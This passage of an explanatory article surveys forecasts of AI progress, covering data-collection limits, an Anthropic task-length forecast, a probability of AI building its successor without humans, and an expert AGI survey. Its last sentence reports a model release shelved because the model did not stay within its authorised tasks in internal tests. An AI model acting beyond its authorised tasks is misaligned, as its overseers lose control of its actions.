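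willdepue nevertheless expects AI to take over most knowledge work, and thinks that existing methods are good enough if developers collect data on every kind of job. By this reasoning progress will continue, but only as fast as people can gather the data, with physical work about three years behind. The same argument that makes physical data valuable also makes its slow collection a brake on progress.

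Others expect no slowdown. Anthropic wrote in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that if the trend in task length holds, AI systems could in 2027 handle tasks that take a person weeks. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a roughly 60% chance that an AI system will build its own successor without human involvement by the end of 2028. Such a system might find ways to learn more from the same data, though it would still have to wait for slow experiments. Anthropic sells AI models, and its forecast for 2027 extends a trend without explaining why the trend should continue.

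The experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute in spring 2026 were more cautious. Their median date for artificial general intelligence, assuming it arrives before 2100, was 2050. The definition required an AI system to outperform top professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. But the institute says recent benchmark results suggest that the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

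If progress slows in 2027, a shortage of data may not be the reason. In September 2026, Reuters relayed a report that OpenAI had shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised tasks during internal tests.
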